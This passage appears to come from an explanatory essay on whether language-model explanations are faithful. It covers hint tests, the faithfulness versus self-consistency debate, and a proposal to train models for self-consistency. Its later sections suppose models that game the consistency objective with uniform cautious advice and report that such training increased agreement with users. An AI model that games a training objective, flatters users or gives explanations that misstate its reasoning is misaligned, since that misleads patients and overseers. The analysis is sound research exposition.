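A model could also pass a hint test by mentioning everything. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation that repeats the whole prompt never omits an influence. It measures the correlation between how much an inserted word changes the answer probabilities and whether the explanation mentions that word. On common-sense questions, the largest Llama 2 model's explanations omitted only 24% of the inserted words that changed its answer, compared with 29% on a task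 about whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation was much lower on the common-sense questions, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the other task. The common-sense explanations mentioned most of the inserted words whether they mattered or not.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's answers with its explanations, and both are outputs, so a good match doesn't show what happened inside the model. For example, a model might use different parameters to choose its answer and to write its explanation, and still produce a matching pair. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

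They also propose CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to compare how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They think it gets closer to the model's inner workings, but still describe it as a measure of self-consistency.

Siegel and colleagues reply that experiments on the prompt do reveal something about the process that produces the answers. If editing a word changes the distribution of answers, the process depends on that word, and any explanation in which the word has no influence is false, whatever the parameters look like. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. Researchers designed one method to detect from a model's activations whether it was giving an answer that it internally represented as untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

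The reply is convincing for claims about which parts of a prompt mattered, but less convincing for claims about how the model used them. Two programs could multiply numbers and always get the same results, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up the answers in a table. If the second program came with an explanation that it used addition, changing the numbers would never reveal the error. Similarly, the clinic can test whether chest pain affected the advice, but it can't establish through input edits alone that the model compared the pain with a particular guideline. Even when the stated reasons match the measured effects, the match covers only the details that the staff thought to edit.

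Siegel and colleagues separate two properties that people often call faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that an explanation reflects the factors behind the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which an experimenter can test by editing that reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness. Dependence alone isn't enough for causal faithfulness, because a model could use words differently than people do, and its reasoning would then determine the answer but misinform the reader. Explanatory faithfulness is enough for a patient who asks whether occupation mattered, but a nurse who wants to change the advice by correcting the reasoning needs causal faithfulness.

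### Self-consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose to train models for the property that these tests measure. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They would also score sets of related outputs with a function φ, which is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version, training maximizes

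ordinary score + λ × average φ,

where λ sets the weight of consistency. The rule for consistency might be that paraphrases get the same answer, or that contradictory statements get contradictory verdicts. It might also be that a model's behavior changes between two prompts as its stated reasons imply, which turns a faithfulness test into a training goal.

If a model's explanation is inconsistent with its behavior, training can change either one. Suppose the patient's occupation influences the triage model's advice, contrary to the model's explanation. Training could correct the explanation or remove the influence. The proposal includes both kinds of training. Both would improve consistency, but only the second would change the advice.

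A model could also meet the consistency goal while ignoring the request. For example, it could tell everyone to see a doctor and explain that it gives everyone this advice. Its answers agree across paraphrases and its explanation is true, so φ is 0, the highest possible value. A rule that opposite questions must get opposite answers would exclude this model, but not a model that gets every answer wrong. That model could accurately explain that it answered "no fever" because the temperature was 39 °C.

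Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency alone can produce degenerate solutions, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far it can change an already trained model. They also say that consistent behavior and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

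The weight λ also matters. Suppose the ordinary score is accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and inconsistent on 15% of related pairs scores 0.90 − 0.15λ. A model that always says "see a doctor" and is right half the time scores 0.50, which is higher if λ is above about 2.7. The clinic would still need to compare the trained model's advice with a doctor's judgment on cases not used in training.
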